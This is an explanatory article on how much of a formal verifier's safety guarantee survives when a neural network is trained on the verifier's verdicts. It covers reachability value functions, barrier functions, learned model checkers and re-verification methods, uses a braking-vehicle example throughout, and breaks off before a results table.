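# What happens to formal safety guarantees when neural networks are trained on a verifier's verdicts

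## What a formal guarantee says, and what a network trained on its verdicts learns

Formal verification proves properties of a system instead of testing for them. A proof that a vehicle stops before a wall covers every run that the mathematical model describes, not just the thousand that somebody tried. Tools for such proofs exist for robots, aircraft controllers, software and mathematical arguments, but many of them are slow, and a robot moving at several metres per second cannot wait minutes for a verdict. Engineers therefore run the tool (the *label source*) beforehand on many examples and train a neural network (the *student*) to reproduce its verdicts. The student answers in about a millisecond, but nobody has proved anything about it, and researchers disagree about how much of the original proof still applies to it.

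### The parts of a guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proved statement with a fixed shape:

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\ \text{under model } M,\ \text{property } P \text{ holds.}$$

Here $X$ is a set of states or inputs, $M$ is a mathematical description of the system, and $P$ is the specification. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) introduces the theory with the example of a vehicle driving straight at a wall. The state is the distance $p$ to the wall and the speed $v$ towards it. Suppose the model $M$ allows braking at any rate up to 2 m/s². A vehicle at speed $v$ then needs $v^2/(2\cdot 2)$ metres to stop, so let $X$ contain the states with at least that much room. The property $P$ is that some permitted way of braking keeps the vehicle from running into the wall. The statement is true and follows from the stopping-distance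 formula.

Each part is also a condition of the guarantee. On a wet floor the brakes may slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², so $M$ no longer describes it. From 4 m away at 4 m/s, where the proof guarantees a stop just at the wall, the vehicle then hits the wall at 2 m/s. At 3 m and 4 m/s the state lies outside $X$, so the proof does not apply. $P$ does not cover a person who steps in front of the vehicle. The proof remains mathematically correct in all of these cases, but it does not guarantee that the vehicle will avoid a collision.

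$P$ also means only that a safe way of braking exists, not that the vehicle's controller will use it. To get the controller to act safely, engineers add a *safety filter*, a component that passes a proposed action if the action keeps the system safe and otherwise changes it.

A car-racing simulation shows what happens when the conditions fail. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of computing which states of a simulated car with five state variables are safe. One classical construction relies on a theorem that assumes unlimited control, but the car's acceleration was limited to 1 m/s². The construction also covered only the edge of the track, leaving out the limits on speed and turning. It classified unsafe states as safe at a rate of 25.51%, and only 68 of 100 runs finished without a collision. The theorem is correct,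 but its $M$ and $P$ did not match the car's.

### Where the labels come from

Much of the work on robots takes its labels from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes a *value function*. Let $c(x)$ be the present distance to failure, which for the vehicle is simply $p$. The value of a state is the smallest distance that will occur along the future path if the controller acts as well as it possibly can:

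$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau \ge 0}\ c(x(\tau)).$$

If $V(x)$ is zero or more, some control still avoids failure. If it is negative, none does. A grid solver finds $V$ by working backwards in time. It stores $c$ at every node of a grid over the state space, picks at each node the control under which the value rises fastest or falls least, changes the stored number by one small time step accordingly, caps the result at $c$, and repeats until the table stops changing. The finished function satisfies an inequality of the form

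$$\min\Big\{\max_{u}\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u),\ \ c(x)-V(x)\Big\} = 0,$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes under control $u$. In words: the best control can always keep the value from falling, the value never exceeds the present distance, and at every state at least one of these limits is exact. For the vehicle the solution is

$$V(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 2}\quad\text{for } v>0,$$

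and $V = p$ when the vehicle stands still or drives away. Under full braking this value stays constant, since every metre of room that the vehicle uses up shortens its braking distance by a metre. Most systems have no such formula. Their grid solutions approach the exact one only as the grid spacing shrinks, so even these labels are slightly off.

A *barrier function* $h$ is a less demanding object. Its nonnegative region may leave out many safe states, provided that the system can never leave the region once inside. The condition that secures this is

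$$\max_{u}\ \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. At every state, in other words, some control keeps $h$ from falling faster than a permitted rate, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the boundary. A controller that always respects this limit can approach the boundary but cannot cross it. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, group barrier functions with other *certificates*, objects whose checked properties prove safety. (They use the opposite sign, with $h \le 0$ as the safe side.) The theorem in their survey requires the condition for all $x$, with no allowance for a few exceptions. The value function meets the condition throughout its own safe region wherever it has a slope, which makes it a natural source of barrier functions.

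Other label sources give yes-or-no results. A *model checker* searches a system model for a run that reaches a bad state. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) did this with dReal, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether any values of the variables can make a formula true. For each sampled state, they first used dReal to try to prove that no run from there reaches an unsafe state within a time limit. If that failed, they tried to prove that some run does. They would have labelled the state unsafe if both attempts had failed, but this never happened in their experiments. For deterministic systems, they also took labels from a numerical simulator, which computes a single run and proves nothing. A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks a mathematical or software proof step by step against the rules of logic,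 and its acceptance or rejection can also serve as a label.

Such tools are worth imitating for their *soundness*. A sound checker never accepts anything that is unsafe or incorrect under its own model, but it may well reject things that are fine.

### Why a network takes over

Grid solvers run out of memory after only a few state variables. Wang and colleagues solved their five-variable car model on a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, about 159 million in total. Adding a sixth variable with 50 grid points would bring that to about 8 billion. Both they and Derajić put the practical limit at about six state variables, which a drone model that includes orientation and rotation rates exceeds.

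Time is the other constraint. According to Derajić, even small problems take seconds to minutes to solve, while a controller may need the safety value and its slope hundreds of times per second. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so the solver has to start again when an obstacle moves. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) gives this as the reason for training one network on a whole family of obstacle layouts.

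Researchers in this literature replace solvers with networks because the solvers cannot run where the robot needs them, not because the networks are more trustworthy. In *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018) replaced the stored table with small classifiers that choose the control directly. For a vehicle with four state variables, this cut the computation from three days to 30 minutes, and they estimated that such networks take about a millionth of the memory of a dense four-variable grid. Phan and colleagues' classifiers returned a verdict in about a millisecond whatever the state, which suits a monitor that has to check a running system.

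### From "every state" to an average

Training in its basic form uses the verdicts and discards the reasoning that produced them. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) sets the task out plainly: each example is a state paired with 1 or 0, the answer to the reachability question, and training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise an error function over the examples. With numerical values in place of yes and no, a typical error function is

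$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(V_\theta(x_i)-V(x_i)\big)^2,$$

where $V_\theta$ is the student and the states $x_1,\dots,x_N$ come from a training distribution $D$. Every label in this sum may carry a proof. A million proved labels are still only a million true statements about a million points, and the vehicle will spend nearly all its time at other points. "For every $x$ in $X$" has become "on average over $D$".

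Some methods train the network directly on the value function's inequality instead of on labels. This still does not guarantee that the inequality holds at every state, because the loss averages the violation over sampled states. *ConDR* (2026), which proposes one such method, notes that these networks recover the exact value function only in the limit as the violation goes to zero over the whole domain.

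A network's largest error can be far greater than its average error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wiggly function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They also proved a theorem about target functions known only to be computable by a ReLU network of a given size (a ReLU unit passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero). Any training method that guarantees a given accuracy at every input needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the network, however the samples are chosen, while a small average squared error needs only polynomially many. With 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients up to 2, guaranteeing an accuracy of 1/1024 everywhere takes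 more samples than there are atoms in the universe.

The theorem describes the worst case over all such targets, but a value function also satisfies a known inequality, which can be checked after training. Berner and colleagues allow that extra knowledge of this kind might avoid the bound. The result therefore shows that more samples alone are a poor way to make a student accurate everywhere, but not that such accuracy is impossible.

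Three gaps can separate the original guarantee from the student's behaviour in use. *Approximation error* is the difference between the student's output and the label source's output on the same input, $e(x) = V_\theta(x) - V(x)$. Because of this error, the guarantee may no longer hold for every input it covered. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs on which engineers trained or tested the student and those it meets in use. A kind of state that made up one in a million training samples may make up one in ten on a particular factory floor, and the average over $D$ would not reveal this. *Model mismatch* is a difference between the system or property that the label source analysed and the real one. It would remain even if the student copied every label perfectly. Derajić likewise notes that a neural approximation cannot inherit a stronger guarantee than its target, and the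 model behind that target, can give.

### What a small error does at the wall

Put the vehicle 3.9 m from the wall at 4 m/s. It needs $4^2/(2\cdot 2) = 4$ m to stop, so the true value is $3.9 - 4 = -0.1$ and no control avoids the wall. A student with an error of +0.2 outputs +0.1, and the verdict is "safe". Even if the vehicle brakes fully from this instant, it hits the wall at

$$\sqrt{4^2 - 2\cdot 2\cdot 3.9} = \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63 \text{ m/s}.$$

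In practice the vehicle would not brake yet, because the verdict does not require it to. A filter that waits for the student's value to reach zero lets the vehicle hold 4 m/s until it is 3.8 m from the obstacle. It then brakes too late and hits the obstacle at about 0.89 m/s.

This is a *false-safe error*: the student labels a dangerous state safe or, when it grades reasoning, a wrong step correct. A *false-unsafe error* is the rejection of a safe state or a correct step. With an error of −0.2 instead of +0.2, the filter would brake 20 cm too early and the vehicle would stop 20 cm short of the wall. False-safe errors reduce safety, while false-unsafe errors reduce usefulness. (Phan and colleagues call the dangerous kind a false negative because "positive" in their work means that failure is reachable.) Ordinary training does not distinguish between them. The squared loss above penalizes both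 equally, and Jang and Xiao point out that the approximation error of a learned value function is not biased toward either sign, so rare obstacle layouts produce false-safe states without warning.

The verdict depends only on the sign of the value, so the size of an error is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. At 10 m and 4 m/s the true value is 6, and a student that outputs 3 still gives the right verdict, though its error is fifteen times as large as before. A small error changes the sign only where the true value is near zero. Suppose the student's output is 0.2 too high everywhere, and the student is tested on states spread evenly over distances up to 20 m and approach speeds up to 8 m/s. The false-safe states form a strip 20 cm wide along the braking curve. The strip covers just under 1% of the tested region, so 99% of the verdicts in the test are correct. But a vehicle that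 keeps driving at the wall under this filter always enters the strip, because the filter lets it pass the last point at which braking would have worked.

A high false-unsafe rate doesn't always hurt performance. One of the learned methods that Wang and colleagues tested had a false-unsafe rate of 36.83% and a false-safe rate of zero. None of its runs had a collision, and the car covered more of the track than it did with any other method, apparently because the network was precise in the states that mattered for racing.

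A filter built on a barrier function needs more than the right sign, because the barrier condition contains the slope $\nabla h$. Take the exact value function as the barrier, with $\alpha(h) = h$, and write $a$ for the braking rate. Distance shrinks at rate $v$ and speed at rate $a$, so the value changes at the rate

$$\dot V = -v + \frac{v}{2}\,a.$$

At 5 m and 4 m/s the value is 1, and the condition $\dot V \ge -1$ requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s², which is firm but within the brakes' capacity.

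Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000p)$ to the value changes no output by more than 0.01, or one centimetre, so the student would score very well on any measure of value accuracy. But the ripple's slope is $10\cos(1000p)$, and the true slope in $p$ is 1, so the student's slope varies between −9 and 11. Near 5 m, where it is 11, the condition requires 21.5 m/s² of braking, more than ten times what the vehicle can produce. About 3 mm further on, where it is −9, the condition permits full acceleration towards the wall. At 4 m/s the vehicle passes through this whole cycle in less than two thousandths of a second, so the filter's commands are useless.

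Real networks do not usually ripple this badly, but something similar may explain an odd result in the racing comparison. Wang and colleagues smoothed one classical certificate, a backup barrier function, so that they could use it in a standard filter. Its false-safe rate was only 2.35%, yet just 73% of the runs were free of collisions. Another construction had a false-safe rate of 8.52%, but 86% of its runs were collision-free. They suspect that the cause was errors from the smoothing and from the slopes computed with it, but they did not test this separately. No neural network was involved, so the difficulty comes from approximation in general. Derajić accordingly treats accuracy in the value, the safe set and the slope as separate properties, since training can achieve one without another.

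Researchers have given four answers to the question of how much of a verifier's guarantee carries over to a network trained on its verdicts. Some consider high accuracy on verified labels enough, because a network that almost always agrees with a sound verifier is almost always right. Others hold that the guarantee covers only the source of the labels, so the trained network needs its own safety proof. A third group accepts a statistical guarantee, using tests on random samples to bound how often the network fails, with a stated confidence. A fourth group expects the network to err and relies on design and run-time checks to make the errors harmless, for instance by letting the network reduce a measured distance but never increase it.

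## The view that high accuracy on verified labels is enough

The first argument for relying on an accurate network is speed, because an exact solver can finish too late to prevent a collision. Derajić measured about one second for a grid solver to compute the value function of a newly observed obstacle layout with three state variables, and about two seconds with five. In one second the vehicle from the braking example, driving at 4 m/s, covers 4 m, which is its whole braking distance. A network trained on the solver's results took about 2 ms, in which the vehicle moves 8 mm.

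Some invented numbers show how far this argument can carry. Suppose a fleet of robots gets into 1,000 situations a year in which only a timely warning prevents a collision. A solver that is always right but finishes in time in only 100 of them prevents 100 collisions. A network that always answers in time and misses 1% of the dangers prevents 990. Anyone who counts collisions will prefer the network, although nobody has proved anything about it. (Similar reasoning led engineers to compress the large lookup tables of aircraft collision-avoidance systems into small networks.)

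### The first learned model checkers

In 2017, researchers were using model checkers to verify neural networks. *How to Learn a Model Checker* instead trained a network to do the model checker's job. The method picks a random state, simulates the system up to a time limit, and labels the starting state dangerous if the run contains an unsafe state. Where dangerous states were rare, the researchers drew extra samples around each one they found, until dangerous and safe states were about equally common. Their simulator recorded the system only at fixed time steps, so the method would have labelled a starting state "safe" if its run was unsafe only between two steps. On three small systems (a model of a spiking neuron, a pendulum and a quadcopter controller), the best classifiers were right on 99.82% to 100% of the test states. The paper describes this level of accuracy as "acceptable in many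 practical applications".

A year later, Phan and colleagues extended the method, which they called Neural State Classification, to six benchmarks, adding a cruise controller, a car's powertrain and a helicopter. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and training on 20,000 labelled states took at most 19 seconds. To get enough dangerous examples, the researchers started in unsafe states and ran a time-reversed model of the system, since every state on a backward run can reach an unsafe one. For each benchmark, the best classifier was right on 99.25% to 99.98% of new test states, with a false-safe rate between 0 and 0.0033. The powertrain was the hardest case. Its classifier was 96.68% accurate with 20,000 training samples and needed a million to reach 99.25%.

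That false-safe rate is a fraction of all test states, not of the dangerous ones:

$$\text{false-safe rate} = \frac{\text{dangerous test states labelled safe}}{\text{all test states}}.$$

The difference matters when dangerous states are rare. If 10% of the test states are dangerous, a rate of 0.0033 means that the classifier misses 3.3% of the dangerous states. If only 1% are dangerous, it misses 33% of them.

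Phan and colleagues also tested whether such figures could be luck. For the false-safe rate they set a limit of 0.2% and compared two hypotheses, a true rate of at most 0.1% and a true rate of at least 0.3%. After $m$ fresh samples with $k$ misses among them, the test computes how much better the second hypothesis explains the data than the first:

$$R = \frac{0.003^{k}\cdot 0.997^{\,m-k}}{0.001^{k}\cdot 0.999^{\,m-k}}.$$

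Each sample without a miss shrinks $R$ by 0.2%, and each miss triples it. The classifier passes when $R$ falls to about 0.01 and fails when $R$ rises to 99, which keeps the chance of a wrong result at about 1% in either direction. If the true miss rate is between 0.1% and 0.3%, the test can go either way. About 2,300 samples without a miss are enough to pass, and each miss adds about 550 to the number needed. One type of network, deep networks with smooth (sigmoid) units, passed this test and a similar one for 99.7% accuracy on all four benchmarks the researchers tried. They left out the helicopter and powertrain benchmarks, whose classifiers were clearly not good enough after training on 20,000 samples.

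A passing result applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. The researchers therefore also tested on states that the system visits when it starts normally. A powertrain classifier whose training data included such states made no errors on 10,000 of them, although its counterpart in the main test had got more than 3% wrong. The cruise controller's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 99.14%. The powertrain result supports the defenders of accuracy, because errors at states that never occur are harmless. But the two results also show that a headline accuracy can be too low or too high for a given use, and one has to know the use to find out which.

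### Hunting for errors and moving the threshold

False-safe errors are the dangerous kind, so Phan and colleagues looked for ways to reduce them, even if the network then classified more safe states as unsafe. In one method, they searched for errors with a genetic algorithm instead of relying on random samples. The algorithm keeps the most promising candidates and varies them, and they used it to find states where the network's output disagreed most with the true label. They retrained the network on the false-safe errors among these states and repeated the search until it found no more such errors.

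For the neuron, quadcopter and helicopter, this took five to ten rounds and brought the measured false-safe rate to zero, with slightly more false alarms. For the powertrain, each round still turned up about 70 misses, and after 150 rounds the false-safe rate had fallen only from 0.33% to 0.15%, while the false-unsafe rate had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%. The paper's "after tuning" range of 0.0015 to 0 comes from these results.

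A theorem in the paper states that, with high probability, the procedure removes all false-safe errors in the limit. The theorem assumes that the search always finds a false-safe error if one exists. But a search that reliable would already be a verifier for the network, since finding no errors would prove that none exist. A genetic algorithm doesn't guarantee this. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions may be hard to guarantee in practice, and the theorem is best read as an explanation of why the procedure tends to help.

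The other, simpler way to make the classifier more cautious is to lower its decision threshold. The network outputs a number $F(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each state $s$, and the state counts as dangerous if $F(s)$ reaches the threshold $\theta$, normally 0.5. On the two benchmarks below, lowering $\theta$ reduced accuracy so little that the loss is worth accepting. On the neuron benchmark, $\theta = 0.32$ cut the false-safe rate from 0.1% to 0.05% and lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, while $\theta = 0.06$ cut the rate to zero and lowered accuracy by 0.37 points. On the quadcopter benchmark, $\theta = 0.16$ was enough to reach zero, and accuracy fell by 0.12 points.

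Still, zero here means zero on the test set. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.06 corrects the dangerous states whose output lies between those two numbers. A dangerous state with an output of 0.01 remains "safe". To rule out every miss, the threshold would have to satisfy

$$\theta \le \min_{s\ \text{dangerous}} F(s),$$

and the right-hand side is a minimum over all dangerous states, including those that nobody sampled. Finding it is a verification problem again, this time about the network. Random tests give only a bound on how common the remaining misses are. If 10,000 independent samples contain none, the true rate can still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, or higher if the same samples served to choose the threshold. (Later monitors that grew from this work use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to flag verdicts that may be wrong.)

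### From an error rate to an hour of driving

A rate of 0.0015 sounds small, but a controller asks for verdicts very often. The safety filters that Derajić ran on a ground robot worked at 200 Hz, which makes 720,000 queries per hour. If a network with the powertrain classifier's tuned error rate were in that position, the expected number of false-safe verdicts would be

$$720{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1{,}080 \text{ per hour}.$$

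Even a classifier with no misses in 10,000 test samples could, at the upper end of its 95% bound, produce 216.

This calculation assumes that the states in use come from the same distribution as the test states. That is enough to give the expected number of misses, but the chance of an hour without a miss also depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the chance is $(1-p)^{720{,}000}$ for an error rate $p$, which is only 49% when $p$ is one in a million. To expect less than one miss in 1,000 hours, $p$ has to be below about $1.4\times10^{-9}$. Showing this by random testing takes around two billion samples without a miss. Labeling them would take one machine 68 years at one label per second, or 25 days at a thousand per second, which a fast simulator of a simple system might manage.

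Errors cluster, though, so treating them as independent is unrealistic. At 4 m/s a vehicle moves 2 cm between two queries, so consecutive states are almost the same and a network that is wrong about one is probably wrong about the next. Phan and colleagues point out that a classifier over real-valued variables has either no false-safe states or infinitely many, and that these states lie along the boundary between the predicted safe and dangerous regions.

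This leads to fewer separate incidents, but worse ones. If the 1,080 misses are scattered singly over the hour, each one delays the brakes by 5 ms. In the worst case the vehicle starts braking 2 cm too late and touches the wall at 0.28 m/s, and in nearly all other cases nothing happens. If the same misses form five patches of about a second each, the error rate is unchanged, but the vehicle covers its entire braking distance in one second, so any of the five patches could end in a collision at full speed.

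The per-hour figure shows that we cannot tell whether a robot is safe just from knowing that 99.85% of verdicts are not false-safe. The number of accidents depends on how the errors cluster and whether the robot enters the regions where they occur, so the per-hour figure is not a forecast of accidents.

### The comparison with hand-made rules

Defenders of accuracy can accept all of this and ask what the robot would use instead of the network. The alternative is usually a rule that an engineer wrote and tuned by hand, such as keeping a certain distance from obstacles, rather than a slower exact solver. Such a rule often has no guarantee for the robot's real braking and steering limits either, so it is fair to compare the two methods by how many collisions each causes.

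Derajić's dissertation from October 2026 has the most direct evidence on this. Its first study tests a planner that computes a short path, drives the first step and plans again, ten times a second. A short path can end just before an obstacle, at a speed or heading from which a collision is unavoidable. Derajić therefore added a requirement that a network trained on reachability solutions rate the last planned state as safe. Two baseline planners used the same robot model, costs and optimiser. One only kept the planned states clear of obstacles, and the other also limited how fast the distance to an obstacle could shrink.

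Each combination of robot model, environment and planning horizon had 100 simulated runs. With a half-second planning horizon, the distance-only planner succeeded in less than 20% of the runs, and the planner with the network beat the better baseline by up to 52 percentage points. The planner with the network kept most of its success rate in a simulated house, although all the network's training data came from a warehouse.

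Derajić then ran the network on a real delivery robot without retraining, and later built safety filters on the same principle. In the table, success means the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Test | With a learned safety function | Best method without one |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, planner, static obstacles, 0.5 s look-ahead | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Same test, 3 s look-ahead | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
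| Delivery robot, planner, crossing pedestrians | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Delivery robot, safety filter, static obstacles | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Simulated quadrotor, safety filter, 200 runs | 91.5% | 58.5% |
| Same test, obstacle sizes not seen in training | 90.5% | 45.0% |

In the pedestrian trials, the distance-only planner collided six times out of ten, while the planner with the network never collided. The quadrotor results match the defenders' argument most closely because they compare the learned filter with a barrier function whose settings were tuned by hand. When the obstacles changed size, the barrier function's success rate dropped by 13.5 percentage points and the learned filter's dropped by one.

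The benefit seems to have come from accuracy. Derajić's filters subtract a learned correction from a measured distance, which limits the errors they can make. A plain network without this limit did almost as well, succeeding in 90.5% and 88.5% of the quadrotor runs and in all ten trials on the delivery robot. In the first study, weighting errors near the safety boundary more heavily in training lowered the share of states wrongly labelled safe from 2.0% to 1.6%, and the success rates stayed level or improved.

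That 1.6% is surprisingly high, about five times the highest false-safe rate (0.33%) among the best classifiers for Phan and colleagues' six benchmarks, though the systems differ. The robot still did better with the network than with the hand-made rules. Part of the explanation must be that the planner separately checked the measured distance to obstacles, replanned constantly and treated obstacles as slightly larger than they were. On the delivery robot, the filter's safety value occasionally fell below zero, meaning that the robot had left the region the network rated as safe, and Derajić credits the padding around obstacles with preventing contact. The collision counts therefore measure the whole system and would not carry over to a robot that relied on the network's verdict alone.

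The hardware tests were also few, as Derajić acknowledges. A robot that fails in a quarter of such encounters would still get through ten of them without failing about 6% of the time. The network's lead over the baselines also shrinks considerably when they can plan further ahead, so some of that lead comes from the baselines' short planning horizons.

Even so, the network clearly does better than hand-made rules, at least on these robots. That does not show that it is safe enough. In Derajić's hardest simulated test for the planner, with six obstacles moving at twice the robot's top speed, the learned method was the best of five at every look-ahead and still failed in 18% to 24% of the runs. If the robot is going to drive anyway and these are the only methods available, being the best of five is a sufficient reason to choose it. If the operator can slow the robot down until an exact solver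 keeps up, or leave it parked, the comparison omits the safer options. In 2018, Phan and colleagues recommended their classifiers for run-time checks where a low probability of false-safe errors is acceptable, and gave monitoring a system's performance as an example.

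## The view that the trained network must be proved safe again

In some uses, even a low probability of missing a danger is unacceptable. A second group of researchers therefore holds that the trained network needs its own safety proof. Many different sets of weights fit the same labels equally well but give different outputs at states between the labeled ones. Derajić also warns in the 2026 dissertation that the exact solution may have properties that a network trained on its values lacks.

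*Re-verification* means proving a property of the trained student itself, independently of how its labels were made. A proof would be just as valid if the network had been trained on wrong labels, though such a network would probably fail the check. Verified labels still help because they make the trained network more likely to pass.

The hard part is choosing a property that a verifier can check. Proving that the student never calls a dangerous state safe would mean repeating the reachability analysis, because whether a state is dangerous depends on everything that could happen from there on. One alternative is to compare the student with exact labels at many points and bound the error in between. The other is to check something like the barrier condition, which involves only one state at a time but still implies safety over a whole run.

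### Covering the state space with test points

Suppose the student's error is at most $\bar e$ at every point of a grid, and every state lies within $r$ of some grid point in each coordinate. If the error can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance (a *Lipschitz bound*), then

$$|V_\theta(x)-V(x)|\ \le\ \bar e + L\,r\quad\text{for every } x.$$

Suppose the braking vehicle is at most 20 m from the wall and travels at up to 8 m/s. Moving both coordinates by $r$ changes the true value $p - v^2/4$ by at most $5r$. If the student's output also changes by at most $5r$, the error changes by at most $10r$, so $L$ is 10. A grid with $r = 0.01$ has 400,000 points, and if the largest error on it is 0.02, the error is at most 0.12 everywhere. Engineers can then subtract 0.12 from the student's output, and every state whose value is still nonnegative is safe. With this margin, the vehicle may stop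 up to 24 cm short of the wall.

This proof assumes exact labels at the grid points and a known limit on the slope of both functions. At $r = 0.01$, it also needs 50 points along each side of a box with sides of length 1, which makes 2,500 points in two dimensions and about $1.6\times10^{10}$ in six. Labelling the six-dimensional grid at a thousand points per second would take half a year.

Finding a good $L$ for a network is a separate problem. The quick method takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplies these factors together. Three layers that each stretch by up to 10 give a bound of 1,000, even if the network's real slope never exceeds 5. With that bound, keeping $L\,r$ at 0.1 requires an $r$ of 0.0001, and the six-dimensional grid grows to about $1.6\times10^{22}$ points.

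### Searching for a counterexample and training again

A solver such as dReal does not need a grid. It can also replace the genetic algorithm in a loop like Phan and colleagues', which searched for errors, retrained the network on them and searched again. The solver either finds a *counterexample*, a state at which the property fails, or proves that none exists. With such a solver, the loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

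The braking vehicle shows how it works. Let the speed be at most 4 m/s, and let the student be a barrier function with one adjustable weight, $h(p,v) = p - kv$. Under full braking, the barrier condition with $\alpha(h)=h$ is

$$-v + 2k\ \ge\ -(p-kv)\quad\text{whenever } p \ge kv.$$

Training on labels might give $k=1$. Every state this student classifies as safe is safe, since $p \ge v$ implies $p \ge v^2/4$ at these speeds. But the solver returns the state 4 m and 4 m/s, where $h$ is zero and falls by 2 per second even under full braking. A filter built on this $h$ would require more braking than the brakes can deliver. Retraining with extra weight on that state might give $k=1.5$, and the solver then returns 6 m and 4 m/s, where $h$ still falls by 1 per second.

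At $k=1.9$ the condition fails only in a small set of states at speeds above 3.8 m/s. These make up 0.025% of all states with distances up to 20 m, so 1,000 random tests would miss them 78% of the time, while a solver that covers the whole region cannot miss them. At $k=2$ there are no counterexamples left, and the proof is complete. The certified region is conservative, though. At 4 m/s it starts 8 m from the wall, which is twice the braking distance.

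Suppose the engineers also want the student to accept a vehicle at 7 m and 4 m/s, which is a safe state. That requires $k \le 1.75$, while the barrier condition requires $k \ge 2$. Every retraining that repairs one violation creates the other, so the loop never ends. A student that can use $v^2$ solves the problem, because $h = p - v^2/4$ meets both requirements. Larger networks can have the same problem, but it is harder to see. All states share the same weights, so a correction at one state shifts the output at others and can produce new counterexamples there. While the loop is running, it is hard to tell whether another round will be enough or the loop will never finish.

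### From a small residual to a small error in the value

A value function takes more work to certify than this barrier function, because the network should match a solution that nobody knows. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, used the fact that the solution satisfies a known equation. For a fixed time horizon $T$ the equation is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\ \max_u \nabla V\cdot f(x,u)\Big\} = 0,\qquad V(T,x)=c(x).$$

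(Their version also includes a disturbance that works against the controller.) The *residual* is the amount by which a network misses the equation. Suppose a solver has proved that the network misses the final condition by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and the equation itself by at most $\varepsilon_2$, at every state and time. To see what follows for the value, raise the network's output a little:

$$W(t,x) = V_\theta(t,x) + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

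At the final time, $W$ is at least as large as the true value. Going backwards from there, the equation prescribes how fast the value falls. The added term rises by $\varepsilon_2$ per second, which is enough to cancel the network's worst possible mistake, so $W$ never falls faster than the equation allows and stays at or above the true value. Lowering the output by the same amount gives a function that stays at or below it. Together,

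$$|V_\theta(t,x)-V(t,x)|\ \le\ \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

A state is certainly safe if its output exceeds this bound and certainly dangerous if its output is below the negative of the bound. A cautious filter treats every state in between as dangerous. The argument applies only to states from which the system stays inside the checked region until time $T$, because it depends on the whole run.

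The paper's only system is a double integrator, a point whose state is its position and velocity and whose acceleration is the control. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. Because a large error in one region can invalidate the bound, the researchers trained on the largest loss in each batch as well as the average. Training to a total error bound of 0.30 took 14 minutes, and the solver dReal took another 23 minutes to prove it. They then tightened the bound by 10%, to 0.27, and dReal found a counterexample within 22 seconds. They retrained the network for three minutes with a tenth of the samples near that counterexample, after which dReal proved the new bound in 46 minutes. It also proved a bound of 0.243 for the same network, in 92 minutes. At 0.2187 dReal found another counterexample, and retraining could not lower the loss enough.

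The result is a real proof, but a loose one. The function $c$ in this example runs from −0.5 at the centre of the starting region to 0 at its edge, so an error of 0.243 is about half of that depth. The run times also show that finding a counterexample is much quicker than proving that none exists. (dReal works with a small numerical tolerance and may report a counterexample that is not one. When it reports that there is none, this is true of the exact problem.)

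### Bounding the network over whole regions

Most of dReal's time goes into reasoning about the network's exact formula. *Bound propagation* replaces each curved or kinked part of the network with straight lines that lie above and below it, and carries these bounds from layer to layer. Suppose the task is to prove that

$$G(x) = 0.1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x$$

is positive for every $x$ between −1 and 1. ReLU never lies below zero, so $G(x)$ is at least $0.1 - 0.5x$. The smallest value of that line is −0.4, which settles nothing. The verifier now splits the interval at 0. On the left half ReLU is exactly zero, on the right half it is exactly $x$, and on both halves $G$ is at least 0.1. The proof is complete after three bounds. A better lower line, $0.5x$ instead of zero, would have proved it without a split.

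*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this on a graphics processor for tens of thousands of regions at once, and also searches for the best lines. It first tries to find a counterexample, then computes bounds for the whole region, and splits the region only where the bounds are too loose. To verify a barrier function, the tool must show that, at every state in a box, either $h$ is negative or the barrier condition holds. The condition is linear in the control, so it is enough to check the extreme controls, which for the vehicle are full braking and full acceleration. If time runs out before the tool finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

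The barrier condition contains the network's slope, which is a product of the slopes of its layers, and a product is not a straight line. If two quantities $y$ and $z$ are at least $l_y$ and $l_z$, however, then $(y-l_y)(z-l_z)\ge 0$, and so

$$yz\ \ge\ l_z\,y + l_y\,z - l_y\,l_z,$$

which is linear in $y$ and $z$. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, applied this step layer by layer, and bounded the system's own equations with straight-line approximations and a proven limit on the remainder. They verified barrier functions for six systems with two to four state variables, using an old consumer graphics card. Each row of the table is a different system.

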